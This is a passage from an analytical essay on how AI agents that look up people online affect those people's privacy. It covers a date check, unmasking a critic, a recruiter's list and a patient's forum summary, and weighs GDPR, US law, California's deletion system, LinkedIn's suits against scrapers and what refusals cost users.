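It is also hard to hold anyone responsible for harm that comes from many users' separate lookups. A platform can sue a company that copies 10,000 profiles, and a regulator can order the company to delete them, though this can be slow, as it was with Clearview. Neither will pursue a user over one lookup. Each user can also truthfully say that his own search barely affected people's privacy in general.

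The company that makes the agent can't say that. If all 10,000 users have the same agent, the company's decision to help with such a request applies to all 10,000 of them. If the company also keeps records of the searches, the separate lookups could become a single database that no user asked for.

### How far small scale excuses an agent

The date check, as the woman first described it, is small enough that a ban aimed at bulk collection is a weak reason to stop her agent. The agent reads one profile and keeps no copy, so it creates no database. Even if thousands of other women ask for the same check, the men lose little obscurity, because the answers only confirm what they have already told their dates.

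The excuse fails if she asks for everything the agent can find. The agent might still open only a dozen pages, but she could learn his commute and the address of his family home. He would also be worse off than most people in a broker's database, because she knows him and will see him on Thursday.

Working on a small scale doesn't make an agent's help less harmful when the man it works for wants to unmask his critic, because the harm falls on the critic even if the agent leaves everyone else alone. A small search may even be worse for bystanders than a thorough one if the agent stops at the first person who seems to fit, since that person may not be the critic.

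The recruiter is hardly working on a small scale. Full profiles of his 5,000 people would cost up to $15,000 at the same price. His list would cost far less because he wants much less information about each person, but it would still be a stored database. An agent that would refuse to compile it in one go should also refuse to compile it through 100 requests for 50 people each.

The patient's agent would read more pages than the woman's or the man's, but it could do the least harm of the four, depending on what goes into its summary. After Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and similar details, at least one model could still identify the person in 85% of their sample from remaining details, such as an unusual job and the years someone held it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that rewrites such details and keeps 72 to 76% of the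 text's usefulness, but doesn't remove the risk completely. The patient's agent can leave such details out of the summary altogether.

A user can also make a large request look small by splitting it up. Someone might ask where a woman works, then which gym she uses, then what time its evening classes finish. Each answer may require reading only one page, and an agent that judges every question separately would probably answer all three, telling the user where and when to wait for her.

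## What protects the exposed people if the agent goes ahead

An agent that ignores a scraping ban does less damage if something else protects the people on the page. The law might restrain the user, people might get copies of their data deleted, or the platform might sue whoever scraped it. These protections work better against companies that collect data in bulk than against one person looking up another.

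### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to someone acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book would have to give everyone in it a privacy notice. The regulation's preamble gives letters, address lists and social networking as examples, provided they have no connection to the person's work or business.

Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limit the exemption. *Lindqvist* (2003) concerned a Swedish woman who volunteered in a Protestant parish and wrote about her fellow volunteers on her website. She mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part time on medical grounds. Sweden prosecuted her under its data protection law. The court held, in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the exemption covers only "private or family life". It did not cover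 publishing the data online, where an indefinite number of people could read it.

The second case concerned František Ryneš, a Czech man who put a camera on his house after people attacked it. The camera also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. In 2014 the court held that this was not a purely personal activity, because the camera was "directed outwards from the private setting", as quoted in Nexus Security's *The CJEU makes a ruling on data protection laws and home CCTV*. The law therefore applied, but that didn't make the filming illegal, because Ryneš could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. Both judgments interpreted an older directive, but according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, the GDPR's exemption is just as narrow.

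The woman checking on her date is probably exempt, because she is asking for her own safety and plans to tell at most one friend. Her agent reads one page once, whereas Ryneš's camera recorded everyone who passed his house, so the cases differ even if a public profile is like a public street. They would be much more alike if she told the agent to check the man's profile every night for new photographs. If she posted what she found in a public group that warns women about local men, she would lose the exemption for the same reason Lindqvist did.

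The man looking for his critic may also be exempt until he publishes the name, although a court could decide that hunting for a stranger's identity has little to do with private or family life. He can do a lot of harm without publishing anything, for example by turning up at the critic's house. Laws against stalking and harassment would then apply, but the critic would already have lost his anonymity.

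The recruiter can't use the exemption, because the list is for his work. He needs a legal basis for collecting the data, and he must generally tell the 5,000 people within a month that he has it and where he got it. The GDPR doesn't require this notice if giving it would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns in its draft on AI training that organisations shouldn't routinely rely on that exception outside archiving, research and statistics. The recruiter would have particular trouble doing so, since his spreadsheet contains everybody's contact details.

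### Who answers for the agent

A user's exemption does not cover the company that provides her agent. The GDPR's recitals say the law still applies to companies that supply the means for personal or household activities. The company's duties depend on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to process data, or a processor, which follows a controller's instructions. The EDPB says the facts of each case determine which role a company has, and that two organisations that decide together why and how to process data are jointly responsible.

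With an agent, the woman and the company divide these decisions in an unusual way. She decides why the agent looks at the man's profile, while the company decides most of the details, including which sites the agent can open, how many pages it reads and how long a record of the visit lasts. She has probably never seen those settings. If the company uses the pages for training, it has its own purpose and would struggle to claim that it was only following her instructions. Its position is less clear if it answers her question and keeps nothing.

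In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. It added that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted in Lewis Silkin, 2026). A company therefore can't escape responsibility by saying that its agent chose the pages itself. One of the new risks the ICO listed is that it can be difficult to work out who is a controller and who is a processor.

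The report sets out early thinking, and the legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the ICO did not intend it as guidance. It is also mainly about organisations, which include the recruiter's business but not the woman. Still, the ICO says that an agent's design affects how data protection law applies to it, and warns about agents that process more personal information than a task needs. This bears directly on the woman's request, because an agent that reads about the divorce of the man's sister to confirm that he is a dentist has processed more than it needs.

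The recruiter and the agent's provider may both have to answer for collecting the data for his list, he as a controller and the provider as his processor or joint controller. For the date check, the provider is probably the only one with duties under the GDPR.

### Public information in the United States

American law gives the exposed people less protection. Many states have general privacy laws, but these typically apply only to businesses above a certain size and exempt publicly available information. California's law covers a business if it has revenue of more than about $26 million a year, if it buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or if it earns half its revenue from selling or sharing data. A recruiter working alone with 5,000 profiles would probably meet none of these conditions, and the woman doesn't run a business.

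Even if the recruiter worked for a large company, the exemption for public information would remove much of the protection. In California, it can cover what people have themselves made available to the general public, such as a job history on an open profile, but it doesn't cover what they shared only with a restricted audience. The exemption is therefore less likely to apply when an agent logs in and reads a profile visible only to the member's connections than when it reads an open page, even if both pages contain the same facts.

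The Illinois biometric law that the ACLU used against Clearview can cover face scans even when they are made from public photographs, and it applies to individuals as well as companies. It could matter to the woman if her agent measured the man's face to compare it with the picture she has. It is less clear whether a general AI model makes such a scan when it simply compares two photographs. The agent could avoid the problem by comparing the man's job and employer instead.

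### Rights that depend on knowing

European law lets people ask an organisation for a copy of their data, object to its use and, in many cases, have it deleted, but they have to know which organisation to contact. The man on the profile page doesn't know that the woman has an agent, let alone which company runs it. He could write to every AI company he has heard of, but he would have to write again after his next date, because that person might also use an agent.

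The ICO expects agents to make the problem worse, because their complexity makes it harder for people to exercise their rights.

LinkedIn used this gap as an argument against hiQ. In a filing quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2021), LinkedIn said that a member cannot make a scraper give up her data or prevent it from using the data for spam. hiQ replied that LinkedIn was only posing as a defender of privacy to shut down a competitor. hiQ may have been right about the motive, but that would not help a member who wanted her data back.

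Even people who know which companies to ask may not get an answer. In late 2025, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, sent deletion requests under an invented identity to 322 data brokers registered in California. The brokers had 45 days to say what they had done, but about 70% never reported a result, according to Help Net Security's *Most data brokers won't tell you what happened to your deletion request* (2026). One broker confirmed a deletion and attached a sample of its records about real people. The brokers had nothing to delete, which may explain why some didn't report a result. When the same group asked for access to a real person's data, 57% of brokers responded.

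### California's deletion system

California has since built a system for people who don't know which brokers hold their data. A resident fills in one form on the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), and every registered data broker must act on it. The state opened DROP to the public in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), the system immediately converts the details a person enters, such as an email address, into a scrambled code called a hash, so brokers don't receive a list of names. The same address always produces the same code. Each broker converts the addresses in its own records the same way, looks for matches and deletes the data attached to them. If a broker has only an old email address for a woman, it won't find her unless she entered that address too.

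CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, gives the first results. By the beginning of October, more than 550,000 people had signed up. Of these, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by at least 100 brokers. The first round was still under way, since brokers had until 29 October to finish it, according to National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY REMINDER* (2026). By 24 November, the agency was reporting more than 600,000 users and an average of over 200 deletions each.

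These numbers are impressive compared with the response to the Irvine requests. But Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that the brokers report them themselves. A broker reports a deletion the same way whether it held a single email address or a full profile. California plans independent audits of the brokers, though Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* (2026) reports that the first would not be due until November 2028. Tobin writes for a company that sells a privacy app, so he has some interest in people doubting that DROP is enough, but his point about the figures is sound.

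DROP would not cover the results of any of the four requests. The woman isn't a data broker, and neither is the recruiter if he keeps the list for his own hiring. Brokers are also allowed to keep publicly available information, such as public records, and only Californians can use DROP.

It does reduce what an agent can find. An agent asked for someone's home address may well get it from a people-search site, which is a kind of data broker. If the registered sites have deleted the address, the agent has fewer places to look. But as Tobin notes, a search for a person's name can still turn up sites that never registered and records taken from government files.

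From January 2027, brokers will have to process new requests every 30 days instead of every 45. Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026) reports that, from the same date, Californians will be able to ask a business to delete information it collected about them from other sources, not just from them. That could include what a large company's agent gathered from websites, but the existing exceptions remain and people will still have to know to ask.

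### LinkedIn's suits against profile scrapers

Platforms can act for members who don't know that anyone has taken their data, and LinkedIn has done so repeatedly. In January 2025 it sued Proxycurl, which was in the same trade as ProAPIs and sold profile data to customers including investors, banks and startups. LinkedIn accused Proxycurl of using fake accounts to copy profiles. According to the complaint, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, LinkedIn restricted most of the accounts within about a day, but by then each had copied dozens of profiles, and Proxycurl opened new accounts faster than LinkedIn could find them.

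Proxycurl closed that July. Its founder, Steven Goh, wrote in Nubela's *Proxycurl Shuts Down. Thank you* (2025) that the business had reached about $10 million in revenue, but that there was no way to win. He said he couldn't have recovered his legal fees even if the court had agreed with him, and that Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, had almost unlimited money. The closure therefore reflects LinkedIn's resources more than the strength of its case. Social Media Today reports that a permanent injunction required Proxycurl to delete the data it had taken without authorisation and to send the order to its customers.

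The ProAPIs case ended in September 2026 with the agreement described earlier, which bars the company from LinkedIn and requires it to delete the data it took. *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that ProAPIs and its partner Netswift also agreed to stop selling the data and using fake accounts.

These cases are the best evidence that a platform's refusal sometimes protects its members. Two large sellers stopped, and the members didn't have to do anything or know about it. But outsiders can't easily verify deletion, and customers may still have the profiles they bought. Goh's team has moved on to a new data company. An AI consultant told Bloomberg Government that one person with advanced AI tools can manage an operation that would have needed a team of engineers five years earlier.

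The suits also work best against scrapers that get past a login. Alex Reese, a lawyer whose firm once represented hiQ, said scraping companies have suffered most when platforms could prove they had done this. That gives platforms a reason to put more pages behind a login, as Meta did after losing its case against Bright Data. The platform's legal position is therefore strongest when a user's agent logs in with her password. But LinkedIn is unlikely to sue anyone over a single profile, or even to notice the visit.

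### If others will collect the data anyway

The suits suggest an argument against obeying scraping bans. Robert Mahari, who studies law and AI at Stanford, said of companies like ProAPIs that after one closes, "the data is gone, and the next one will pop up". He was talking about how little a platform can do against scrapers abroad. Someone could extend his point and argue that if brokers already have everybody's profile, an agent that declines to open it inconveniences its user without protecting anyone.

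This is sometimes true. If a man's phone number was in the 2021 Facebook leak and he has never changed it, it has been free online for years, so an agent does very little for him by refusing to read it from his profile. The argument also holds for the date check, since the woman can open the page herself.

But even if a copy of the data exists elsewhere, this user may not be able to get it. Clearview AI has billions of images of faces, but its settlement with the ACLU bars it from selling searches to most private individuals in the US. If a man photographs a stranger on a train, Clearview's having her picture doesn't much help him learn her name, but an agent that ran the search for him would. The relevant question is how likely this particular user is to get the same answer without the agent.

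For the anonymous critic, that chance may be low. Nobody has connected his name to his posts yet, so no broker's file lists them together. Even if other companies have copied every post, he stays anonymous until somebody compares them. An agent that made the connection would be uncovering something he had kept private, rather than copying something already in circulation.

Declining can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. In the earlier example, 1,000 people asked for the name behind an account, and 50 of them were dangerous. Even if 40 of those 50 found the name with another tool, declining would still protect the people the other ten were looking for.

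The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that an agent is just one more individual. The developer's decision applies to every user who makes the same request. Even if only one in 100,000 of an agent's ten million users asked it to unmask somebody in a given month (a made-up rate), the decision would apply to 100 people that month.

The developer could reply that its users may switch to a competitor. Developers already disagree about robots.txt, and a determined user can run an open-weight model on his own computer, with no company to refuse him. One developer's restraint therefore protects people less than a rule that all the large developers follow. But that restraint still stops users who are only curious or briefly angry and wouldn't bother to install another model.

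### What deference costs users

All this has to be weighed against the needs of people who have good reasons to ask. If the agent refuses, the woman with a date usually loses two minutes. She loses more if she can't read the page without an agent, or if the man has a common name and she has to sort through a dozen profiles on the way home from work. Someone about to send a deposit to a landlord he has never met may not know what to look for without help, and if he gets it wrong, he loses a month's rent.

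A refusal can also leave the exposed person worse off. If the agent won't read the man's profile, the woman may pay a people-search site for a report with his old addresses and the names of his relatives. She would then learn far more about him than she wanted to know, from a company he has never heard of, even though the profile he wrote himself would have answered her question.

A refusal would be harder on the patient, who might spend two and a half hours reading posts while she feels ill. The other protections do little for the members of her forum, since a volunteer who runs a small site can't sue scrapers the way LinkedIn does. But the members don't need much protection from a summary that names nobody, and refusing to write it would mainly hurt a patient like them.

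The recruiter loses less, because he can use the platform's hiring tools, and if he is in Europe, he would have to write to all 5,000 people anyway. In the United States, the members have much weaker rights against him, so the agent's refusal protects them more there, while he loses about as much as he would in Europe.

The man who wants his critic's name loses the most if the post is defamatory, because going to court is slow and expensive and he may never get an answer. But the critic would have almost no protection if the agent named him. DROP doesn't cover what a private user knows, the platform probably wouldn't notice the search, and a right to deletion can't make the angry man forget the critic's name.
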